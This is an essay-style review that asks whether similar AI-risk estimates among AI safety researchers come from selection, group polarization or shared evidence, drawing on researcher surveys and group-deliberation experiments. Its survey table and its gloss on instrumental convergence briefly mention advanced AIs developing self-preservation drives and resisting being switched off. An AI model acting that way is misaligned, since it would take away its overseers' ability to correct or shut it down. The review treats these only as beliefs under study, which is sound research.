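# Group polarization, selection and shared evidence as explanations of similar AI risk beliefs in the AI safety community

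## How alike AI risk beliefs in the safety community are

Researchers who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing severe harm, give much higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe than most other AI researchers do. Selection, group polarization and shared evidence are competing explanations for this difference. Which one is right matters to outsiders, because agreement among fifty people is stronger support for a view if each of them worked through the evidence alone than if they adopted the view from one another. None of the three explanations settles whether the view is true, since people can adopt a true belief from their friends, and careful people can all be wrong if they share the same misleading evidence.

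Here, "the AI safety community" means the overlapping set of researchers, policy staff, funders and forum writers who work on reducing severe risks from advanced AI. It has no membership list. Many of its members summarize their view as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People differ on what counts as comparable and on the time limit, which complicates the comparisons below.

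A within-person change is the difference between one person's estimates at two times. Someone who said 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2025 has changed by 20 percentage points. A group's average can rise even if no one's estimate changes. For example, a group of five people at 5% and five at 45% averages 25%. If three of the people at 5% leave, the average rises to 34%.

Selection raises the community's average level of worry about AI risk because the people who join, stay and speak up were more worried to begin with.

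In group polarization, discussion moves a group's members further in the direction they already leaned on average. According to this explanation, people are somewhat worried about AI risk when they join the AI safety community, and talking to each other makes them more worried.

According to the shared-evidence explanation, members agree because they responded sensibly to the same good evidence. Their estimates of AI risk may well have risen after they joined, but an outsider who saw the same evidence would have raised their estimate by about as much.

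Someone who calls the community homogeneous could mean that its average belief is far from the average among outsiders, that its members differ little from each other, or that hardly anyone in it is at one end of the range. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a group whose risk estimates are spread evenly from 10% to 90% has a high average and nobody near the bottom, but its members still disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy.

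### The average, compared with outsiders

The best-known figures for outsiders come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. On the plainest version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median for a similar question in 2016 was also 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when the FAQ came out.

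*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger survey, which asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to describe in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI. It analyses 4,260 questionnaires. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, while alignment and control (whether AI systems do what people want) came up in 4.0% and existential risk in 3.4%. Only 9% of respondents thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. These results don't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about disinformation.

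For a comparison of insiders and outsiders it is better to have both groups answer the same questions at the same time. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did this with 111 AI experts, whom he sorted by the kind of work they do. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before a short reading experiment that belongs to a later section. AGI in these statements stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. Six of the nine statements give the picture:

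| Statement (mean agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
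| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gap on the first statement is about 1.7 points on a scale that spans only four. In the last two rows, safety researchers were barely more convinced than the others that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, and the industry people most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time. The differences between the groups therefore don't come from a general habit of giving the gloomier answer.

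Safety researchers made up 9.3% of Field's sample, and most of them came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. All nine averages that Field reports for them are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, 1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that the group had only seven people. A gap of 1.7 points is still about three and a half standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But safety researchers from outside the fellowship might have answered differently.

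Whether a person considers a risk "overstated" depends on what they have heard others claim. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 10% may agree that the risk is overstated if her colleagues talk of 50%, and disagree if they dismiss the subject. Field's survey shows a large difference in attitude, but we can't infer a difference in p(doom) directly from it.

Views outside the safety community are changing too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Among the general public, about two-thirds of respondents in a US poll warned of a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Neither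 result is a probability, so neither can replace the 5% median. But they make it risky to attribute the whole difference between safety researchers' views in 2026 and AI authors' views in 2023 to membership of the safety community.

### The spread among members

The claim that the community is homogeneous is mostly wrong in the second sense, that its members differ little from one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety for years, puts the risk at 99.9%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at at least 10% and thinks even that is "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance at more than 10% within ten years,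 according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Estimates of 10% and 99.9% differ by a factor of about 9,000 when expressed as odds (1 to 9 and 999 to 1). Someone with the lower estimate can hope that good engineering and sensible regulation will be enough, while someone with the higher one has no reason to want advanced AI built at all.

Publicly stated estimates like these are a poor sample, because reporters seek out striking numbers and people who find the exercise silly don't volunteer one. But an invitation-only poll of community leaders in February 2026 found a similar spread. It asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares AI authors' answers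 to the 2023 question with those of 241 language models, gives a standard deviation of 23 points for the AI authors. By this measure, the leaders disagreed about as much as AI researchers in general do.

Measuring disagreement in percentage points may slightly overstate how divided the community is compared with outsiders. Many outsiders' answers lie between 0.1% and 5%, a fiftyfold difference in risk but a gap of less than five percentage points. Measured in odds, outsiders would probably be more divided than the community. Even so, the community's answers range from 5% to 95%, which is too wide to count as a single shared position.

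### The empty end

Answers near zero are rare inside the community, but a good many AI authors gave them in 2023. At least half of those authors answered 5% or less, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0 to 70%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* also records. A survey in early 2021 covered people working on long-term AI questions at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of its respondents, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

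That wording covers much more than extinction, which will have raised the figure. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, the post with the 2021 figures, also suspected that publicity had selected for lower estimates and that knowing who ran the survey had influenced respondents. Still, 91% is much higher than the 38 to 51% of AI authors who gave a chance of at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction.

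The result from Field's small group is consistent with this. Its seven members averaged 11/7 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale that starts at 1 and where 4 or higher means agreement. Their answers add up to 11, and two people agreeing would bring the total to at least 13. So at most one of the seven can have agreed, compared with 43% of the whole sample.

The community's definition partly explains its lack of members who think the risk is nil. The community consists of people who work on reducing severe risks from AI, and somebody who sees no such risk will usually find other work. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts p(doom) at effectively zero according to Field, is outside the community more or less because he holds that view.

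But the definition only excludes people near zero, so it leaves room for someone at 1%. A 1% chance of human extinction would be a good reason to spend a career on the problem, as people do on far smaller risks. One might therefore expect a fair number of safety researchers to think that things will almost certainly go well and that the remaining risk is worth working on, but nobody in the leaders' poll gave an answer below 5%. The possible reasons belong to different explanations: many people at 1% may exist but not get invited or not speak up, few may ever join, or they may join and then change their estimates.

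### What wording and silence do to the numbers

This evidence comes from people's answers to unusual questions, and small changes in wording can change the answers a good deal. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question. The first asked how likely it is that advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second asked only about cases caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first but added a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the first, even though the second should have received the lower number because it covers only one of the ways the outcome could happen.

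The answer format may matter much more than that. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues showed people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, the effect has been found only once, and that people who mean one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1% than 5%. That seems right about the median, but it gives less reason to think that a person who writes 5% has a settled belief that the risk is about 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who doubts that most respondents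 perform a careful risk analysis.

Definitions of catastrophe differ even more widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if the world carries on as usual. Because a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, these estimates aren't comparable to a 5% median for extinction, and the panel can't serve as the outsiders in a comparison of p(doom).

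Survey results may also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The median answer was in the 40–60% bin, compared with 5% among AI authors. Likely reasons for the difference include an audience that had chosen to attend, an extra parenthetical in the question, tick-boxes instead of free numerical answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, but it is unknown how much each contributed. If a public lecture can draw an audience whose median is about ten times that of AI authors, a high average among people who chose AI safety as a career is less surprising.

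Most researchers who receive these surveys don't answer them. Field estimates that 10% of the people he wrote to responded, and AI Impacts got 15% in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey. Both figures are defensible, because of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 4,260 were included in the analysis.

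A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who decline think differently from those who answer. Dietterich, for example, told Scientific American that he had read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation simply because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her for more work. She suspects that the respondents skew junior.

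AI Impacts defends its survey by pointing out that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. Its best argument is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, who were unlikely to have taken part to express fears about it.

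This is a good defence of the median, but the share of worried researchers is more sensitive to non-response. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and researchers with this view were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be 25%. If worried outsiders are more likely to respond, as the critics suspect, then outsiders as a whole are less worried than those who respond, and the gap between them and the safety community is larger than the surveys show. Non-response could make the true gap smaller only if less worried members of the safety community also stayed out of the polls. That may well happen, but we can't check this with the surveys above.

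### What is left to explain

People in AI safety disagree widely about p(doom), but few put it in the low range where at least half of AI authors put theirs. That similarity needs explaining, and so does a small set of connected beliefs that sets them apart from their colleagues elsewhere: that AGI is close enough to worry about, that present methods may be enough to get there, and that an off switch won't be much help.

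Surveys of this kind can't show how that came about. None of them has an estimate from before a respondent joined the community, so they can't separate people who arrived worried from people who became worried later. Field's most suggestive correlation is that respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would fit the shared-evidence explanation. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about instrumental convergence, or newcomers may pick up both the term and the worry from the same colleagues.

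## The case that selection explains the similarity

According to the selection explanation, people surveyed in AI safety hold similar beliefs about AI risk mostly because of who chose to enter the field. People who find it plausible that advanced AI could wipe out humanity apply for jobs in AI safety, while those who find the idea silly work on something else.

### How much joining alone can do

Take 1,000 people who have heard of AI risk and suppose, with invented numbers, that the worried ones are likelier to take up AI safety work:

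| p(doom) | People | Share who join | Joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 5% | 250 | 2% | 5 |
| 20% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.3% | 33 |

The 1,000 people average 6.35% and the 33 joiners average about 30%, though no one changed their mind. The joiners' answers also vary more than those of the original 1,000 (a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 11), because most of the 1,000 answered 1%. So the wide spread of answers in the February 2026 poll of community leaders is not evidence against selection.

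The joiners' average estimate exceeds the original average by the covariance between people's estimates and their chances of joining, divided by the average chance of joining. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.0077, and dividing by 0.033 gives the gap of 23 percentage points. If everyone started with the same estimate, or if worried people were no more likely to join than others, the covariance would be zero and selection would not change the average.

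Survey results also fit the selection explanation. The AI authors surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the less worried half of them would never work on AI safety and the other half would all join at the same rate, those who joined would average between 27% and 32%, because the less worried half must average between 0 and 5%. In the leaders' poll, the mean was 34% and the median was 25%.

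This comparison is rough because the two groups answered differently worded questions, and many members of the AI safety community have never published at an AI conference. Still, removing the less worried half of ordinary AI researchers moves their average most of the way to the leaders' average and leaves no answers at the low end of the range.

### Who joins

In a 2023 post about his unease with very high estimates of AI risk, Nuño Sempere quoted a discussion among members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. One member argued that someone whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million won't spend years as a dissenter in the field. The examples were neuroscientists who doubt that adding layers to a neural network will produce the relevant abilities, engineers who find progress in machine learning slow, and policy people who expect AI to be basically safe by default.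 The more sensible these people are, the more their absence should worry those who stay, because a really good sceptical case might take years of work and the people who could have done it went elsewhere.

The same forecaster compared AI safety with Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so even a fair-minded newcomer to the literature will find that the defenders have an answer to everything. The forecaster added that this doesn't make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution compiled similar collections of replies to creationists. Sempere finds the argument strong. A commenter found it much weaker, partly because people have argued about AI risk for so long that few big considerations can still be missing. That objection is more about the available arguments than about who joins the community.

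Sempere also recommends a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell, who described what happens when people hear the case for an unusual belief in several rounds. How convincing a person finds each round depends on its true strength plus a random error. People who aren't convinced stop, and the others go on to the next round.

If there are five rounds and each convinces 60% of those who hear it, then of 1,000 people, 600 go on to the second round, 360 to the third, 216 to the fourth and 130 to the fifth, and 78 accept the whole case. About 92% of them rejected it at some point. Yet the believers can truthfully say that most people who heard all of it agree with them. They can also say that most people who reached the step where a particular sceptic stopped accepted that step. *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* adds that believers take their critics' bad arguments as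 a sign that their own view is right, although most critics of any idea would argue badly whether or not it was true.

In Trammell's process, unlike in the table above, people can change their minds. A newcomer with no opinion might estimate the risk at 10% after one round and 30% after three. A survey that followed the remaining members would record rising estimates, even though the group looks so united only because everyone else has left. Evidence that members became more worried after first encountering the subject therefore doesn't rule out this kind of selection.

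People who want to join the field also have to be accepted. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, and getting in became nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.) With that many applicants, the people who choose among them greatly influence what the field believes.

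People who hire for AI safety teams can shape the community's beliefs without asking applicants about p(doom). Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had just vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone familiar than a random person from the internet. If acquaintances tend to think alike, hiring them makes the community more alike in its beliefs. Friends, at least, seem to be similar from the start. In Medical Xpress (2016), the emotion researcher Wendy Berry Mendes comments on a large field study of friendship and concludes that friends resemble each other more because they were already similar than because they influenced one another.

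### Who leaves

Some people join with doubts and later drop out. If two of the three joiners at 1% and three of the five at 5% left, the average among the rest would rise from 30% to 34%. That is much smaller than the earlier rise from 6% to 30%, because most of the people who might have left never joined.

There is some evidence from other fields that misfits leave. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, describes a study by Susan Jackson and colleagues of 939 executives in 93 top management teams at American banks and financial holding companies. Executives who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave. But they differed in things like age, education and military experience, and it's a guess that differences in p(doom) have the same effect.

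Departures could also lower the average. Someone who puts p(doom) at 99% may decide that further research is pointless and stop. A low estimate doesn't force anyone out either. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom insiders place at the sceptical end, once put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1% or less and kept working on the subject. But the forecaster whom Sempere quotes argues that Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, another such sceptic, both still think AI is a very big deal, so if they count as the sceptics, the whole discussion must be far from what most educated people think.

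### Who gets invited and heard

A member can hold an unusual view for years without anyone outside the community learning of it. Transformer reports that to post on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of the discussion site LessWrong, a writer must first gain "significant trust" from existing members. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A sceptic could earn that trust, but would have to earn it from people who disagree with them.

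The February 2026 poll drew a similar complaint. It surveyed people attending a summit on existential risk, 59 of whom let the organisers publish their answers. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, given them memos by prominent holders of that outlook, polled them, and then reported the results as what leaders in AI safety agree on. The commenter guessed that the invited circle accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

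An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the results showed a wide range of views. The write-up had also warned that its sample probably leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously. The complaint was mainly about the respondents' priorities, such as how much effort should go into preventing a small group of humans from seizing power with AI, but it applies equally to their risk estimates.

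It is less clear that the invitations raised those estimates. Another commenter listed five groups who think differently from the summit's core: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. The first two groups are probably more worried than the average member, so having more of them at the summit would have raised the average estimate. The guest list may well have narrowed the range of views without raising the median estimate.

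In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic describes these filters as a loop. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and its donors dominate AI safety funding.) People who feel a strong sense of urgency about AI join the field and become senior. They then set the research agenda and give grants to work that fits it, which draws in more people like them. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer.

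This loop combines selection with influence, because in its last step newcomers adopt the outlook of the people above them. A reader objected that the description doesn't fit the wider field, where many people are careful about uncertainty and also worry about war, inequality and the climate. The critic agreed that the description was only about AI safety people within effective altruism.

### Evidence from ordinary workplaces

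Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, proposed a general theory of this kind in 1987, called attraction-selection-attrition. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, quote his claim that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". According to the theory, an organisation attracts applicants who resemble its members, hires those who resemble them most, and loses those who don't fit, so its staff become much alike over the years. Schneider uses "selection" only for the hiring step.

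*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018) used several waves of data to separate the effects of attraction, hiring and attrition. Hiring contributed most to similarity within organisations, while attraction contributed most to differences between them. If AI safety works the same way, the community differs from outsiders mainly because of who finds the work appealing, and its members resemble one another mainly because of whom organisations hire. However, the study measured personality traits such as extraversion, and opinions about AI may behave differently.

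Billsberry's own test went against Schneider. It compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with the values of the companies' staff and of people looking for similar work elsewhere. After allowing for the type of work applicants were choosing, Billsberry found no sign that they preferred companies whose values they shared. This result counts less against the selection explanation in AI safety, where choosing the type of work already means accepting much of the belief that AI is risky. People who see no risk from AI seldom go into the field, whereas an accountant can work for an electricity company with almost any set of values.

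If attrition makes staff more alike, long-serving staff should resemble each other more than new staff do. Denton (1999) tested this in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, using personality questionnaires from 87 managers at a bookshop chain. The long-serving managers were more alike on three of the four scales, but chance could easily account for the differences. On the fourth scale, extraversion, they were more varied.

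Denton points out that data on current employees can't separate the effects of attraction, hiring and attrition. Surveys of the AI safety community have the same weakness because they don't include people who never applied, rejected applicants or members who quit.

Some of the research behind Schneider's theory supports influence rather than selection. Billsberry recounts that Theodore Newcomb studied a women's college with a strong liberal tradition and found that many students from conservative backgrounds adopted liberal attitudes to gain their classmates' acceptance. A poll of only the final-year students could not have distinguished these students from those who arrived liberal.

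### What selection can't produce

Selection can explain the similarity only if people differ before they join, as AI authors certainly do. But many people who later join the community may have had no real estimate before they met it, and would have said 2% on one day and 20% on another. Perhaps they brought a disposition, such as a willingness to take strange arguments seriously. Selection for that disposition is quite plausible, but it doesn't explain how these people got from no estimate to 30%.

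Selection also can't create estimates that nobody in the source population held. In the invented example, the joiners could never average more than 50%, however steeply the joining rates rose. Sempere mentions meeting someone at an effective altruism social event who gave a 96% chance of doom by 2070. Estimates like this are unusual but do occur elsewhere. About one in twenty AI authors answered 70% or more, though some of them may belong to the safety community. So this limit doesn't rule out selection as an explanation of high p(doom).

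Selection is a weaker explanation for the set of connected beliefs that distinguishes safety researchers, such as that AGI is near and that an off switch won't help much. If people join because they have a high p(doom), the community will also gain people who think AGI is near, but only to the extent that the two beliefs already go together among outsiders. If members hold the whole set much more consistently than equally worried outsiders do, selection can't be the only reason.

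Selection also can't explain a change in any one person's estimate. Sempere has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often become more worried. To the extent that such changes occur, the selection explanation is incomplete.

People also join the field for reasons that have little to do with worry about AI. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety is a "super, super hot topic" among students. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed the popularity of one branch of this research to students needing advisers, funders needing people to give grants to, and free pizza. Others join because they have friends in the field or like the technical problems.

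Joiners like these weaken the effect. If 33 more people joined the 33 in the table, with estimates typical of the original thousand, the average would drop from 30% to 18%. So if how worried people were when they joined were the whole explanation, the community's average should have fallen as the field became fashionable, unless the people who choose among applicants made up for it. Falling estimates among newcomers would fit the selection explanation well. But if newcomers arrived with much lower estimates than older members and the community's average stayed the same, something would have to be raising the newcomers' estimates after they joined.

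The shortage of very low answers may partly reflect a habit of speech. A commenter on Sempere's post suspects that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule the outcome out, and observes that hardly anyone says 0.1%, although the uncertainty seems large enough to allow it. If so, neither selection nor discussion is needed to explain that part of the shortage.

### No outside group is neutral

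Selection also changes the group that people leave. Those who raise the safety community's average by joining it lower the average of the group they came from. In the invented example, the 967 people who stay average 5.6%, down from 6.35% before the others left. The effect is small there because so few leave. In a university department where only a handful of people took AI risk seriously, a few departures could remove nearly all of them.

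Selection also shapes sceptical research communities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". A doctoral student worried about extinction had good reasons to keep quiet or to move to a non-profit. Selection also affects who joins, stays and gets heard among people who build careers on arguing that AI risk is hype, and they are no more likely than safety researchers to have started with a neutral view.

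People who build AI systems are an imperfect comparison group too. Sempere would like to know what impression they get from working with the most advanced models, but notes that many of them have already heard the safety community's concerns. Their employers also affect what outsiders hear. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for making claims about how good AI will be is "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. Members of the public haven't chosen a side through their careers, but most haven't studied the arguments either.

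The difference in beliefs between safety researchers and other AI researchers therefore reflects selection in both groups. Its size doesn't show which group is closer to what a capable person with no prior leaning would conclude after studying the question. The best substitute for a neutral group would be people picked at random and paid to hear the arguments on both sides to the end, including those who would normally stop after the first round. Trammell thinks most of them would remain unpersuaded if the belief had spread through the kind of filtering he describes.

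## What happens when like-minded people deliberate

If people become more worried about AI after they join the safety community, some of that change may come from talking to one another. Psychologists have been studying how discussion shifts opinions since the 1960s. None of the experiments below is about AI, but they give an idea of how far a short conversation can move people's opinions, and in which settings it moves them back towards the middle.

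### From the risky shift to a "law"

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the risks people accept alone with those they accept in a group. In a typical dilemma, an engineer with a secure job gets an offer from a new company that may fail. Respondents choose the lowest chance of the company's success, such as 1 in 10 or 3 in 10, at which he should take the job. After discussion, Stoner's groups accepted a lower chance of success than their members had on average accepted alone. Psychologists called this the risky shift. It surprised them because earlier experiments had led them to expect groups to settle near the average of their members' views.

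Groups can also shift towards caution. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* compares American groups that were initially inclined to take risks with Taiwanese groups that were initially averse to them. Each shifted further in the direction it already favoured.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni named the general phenomenon group polarization in 1969. They had 140 male secondary school students discuss Charles de Gaulle and the Americans, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. *Group-Induced Extremization*, an early review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that the students' average opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18 on a scale from −3 to +3, and their opinion of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The review also covers an experiment by David Myers and George Bishop, who sorted people into racially prejudiced and unprejudiced groups. On a 19-point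 scale, the prejudiced groups moved about two points further towards prejudice and the unprejudiced groups moved half a point further away from it.

Thirty years later, in *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) used these findings to make a general prediction about deliberating groups, from juries to political parties. For instance, people who consider global warming a serious problem will probably insist on severe measures after talking to each other. In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) added that groups shift more if their members start out extreme or share a strong identity, as Republicans or lawyers do. He also argued that large shifts are more likely if like-minded people meet regularly without much exposure to competing views.

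Discussion among people who already agree and have little contact with opponents is called enclave deliberation. Sunstein thinks it can lead to fanaticism but also sees it as a safeguard. Mixed groups give the least weight to what their low-status members say, so some views get a proper hearing only if the people who hold them first develop them among themselves. AI researchers who worried about extinction might likewise never have developed their arguments in a department where everyone else thought the subject was silly.

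### What group polarization is not

Conformity brings a group's members closer together without necessarily moving their average, while group polarization moves the average. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* describes a 1936 example of conformity, in which Muzafer Sherif asked people to say aloud how far a point of light had moved, and their judgments converged on the middle of the range. Many groups show both effects at once, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

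Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the bad decisions that close-knit groups make when members keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement. A group can polarize even when its members voice every doubt they have, because hearing new arguments for their own side can still make them more convinced.

In everyday use, "polarization" means that two groups move further apart, but group polarization can happen in a single group while everyone else's views stay the same. If AI safety researchers and people who dismiss AI risk each talk mostly among themselves, both groups may polarize, which would widen the gap between them.

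A group's average can also become more extreme without any member moving further from the middle. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who rate a statement at +5, +2, +1 and −2, for an average of 1.5. If the dissenter moves to 0 and the others don't move, the average rises to 2. The review attributes much of the shift in the early experiments to minorities who moved towards the majority in this way.

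The equivalent in AI safety would be newcomers who arrive with an estimate of 1%, talk to colleagues whose estimate is 30%, and move up to 15%, while their colleagues don't move. This would help explain why so few members give very low estimates, but not how anyone came to say 90%.

### The Colorado experiment

In the best-known modern demonstration, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people in ten like-minded groups, some from mostly liberal Boulder, Colorado, and the others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed three issues for 15 minutes each: global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members rated their views privately before and after the discussion.

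In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group moved further in the direction it already leaned. If each discussion had been equally likely to go either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 34,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although this figure somewhat overstates the case against it, because each group held three of the discussions and a talkative member could have swayed all three.

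The conservative groups' average support for the United States signing a treaty on global warming fell from 5.13 to 2.97 on a scale that ended at 10. The liberal groups' average rose from 9.19 to 9.44. The liberal groups had little room to go higher, so their small rise doesn't mean that liberals are harder to influence. The gap grew from about 4 points to about 6.5.

The conservatives had started close to the middle of the scale, so they had hardly any lean to amplify on this question, yet they moved by more than two points in 15 minutes. Their general outlook may have pushed them in that direction, or a few confident opponents of the treaty may have persuaded the undecided. Either way, people don't need a strong opinion on a question to move a long way in like-minded company. The same could happen to somebody who joins an AI safety reading group with only a vague sense that AI might be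 dangerous.

Members also came to agree more with each other. The standard deviation of the ratings within the median group fell from 1.17 to 0.69, a drop of about 40%. The ratings were private, so people were probably not just saying what their group wanted to hear. The shift also can't be a statistical artefact of picking people with strong views, because such people tend to give milder answers when asked again.

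We can't tell from the experiment whether the new opinions lasted beyond that day. Participants also talked freely, with nobody there to argue the other side. Schkade and colleagues expected similar results in real life unless organisers introduced safeguards, and other researchers have tested their effects.

### When discussion moderates

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has spent decades running deliberative polls. The organisers draw a random sample of the public, send everyone balanced briefing material and assign them at random to small groups with a moderator. Between group discussions, participants question panels of experts. Sunstein acknowledged in 1999 that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize, and attributed this to the briefing material.

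In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) analysed 21 of these polls, with 372 small groups and 2,601 group-issue pairs. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of these pairs. Overall, groups moved towards the middle by about 2% of the scale. Members came to agree more in 59.5% of cases, but the typical change was tiny.

This is strong evidence that discussion doesn't necessarily polarize people. It is weaker evidence about enclaves, because random assignment puts people who disagree in the same group. Luskin and colleagues warn against equating everyday conversation with deliberation. In their view, ordinary discussions involve little weighing of arguments and a lot of approval-seeking, and should be expected to polarize people.

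The newest studies of deliberative polls agree with the older ones. Young Jee Kim's *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026) uses transcripts of an online poll of young American adults to test whether lopsided groups produce lopsided arguments. They didn't do so predictably, and fewer than half of the 453 group-issue combinations polarized. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization*, a field experiment on American fiscal policy, also reports results that don't fit Sunstein's law.

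*Beyond Polarization* (2026) points out that averages hide much of what happens in a discussion. If everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the group's average, the members keep their order from most to least favourable, which would fit simple conformity. If some former sceptics end up among the strongest supporters, and some former supporters among the strongest sceptics, people have more likely reconsidered the question. Participants in several large online polls changed places in this order more than the control groups did, while their spread of opinion shrank on some issues and grew on others.

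Testing what safeguards do in an enclave requires putting like-minded people together deliberately, as Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) did in Finland for *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*. They surveyed people's views on immigration, left out those in the middle, and assigned 207 of the others to like-minded or mixed groups. Everyone got a factual briefing, and a moderator read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons. The discussions lasted about four hours, including lunch.

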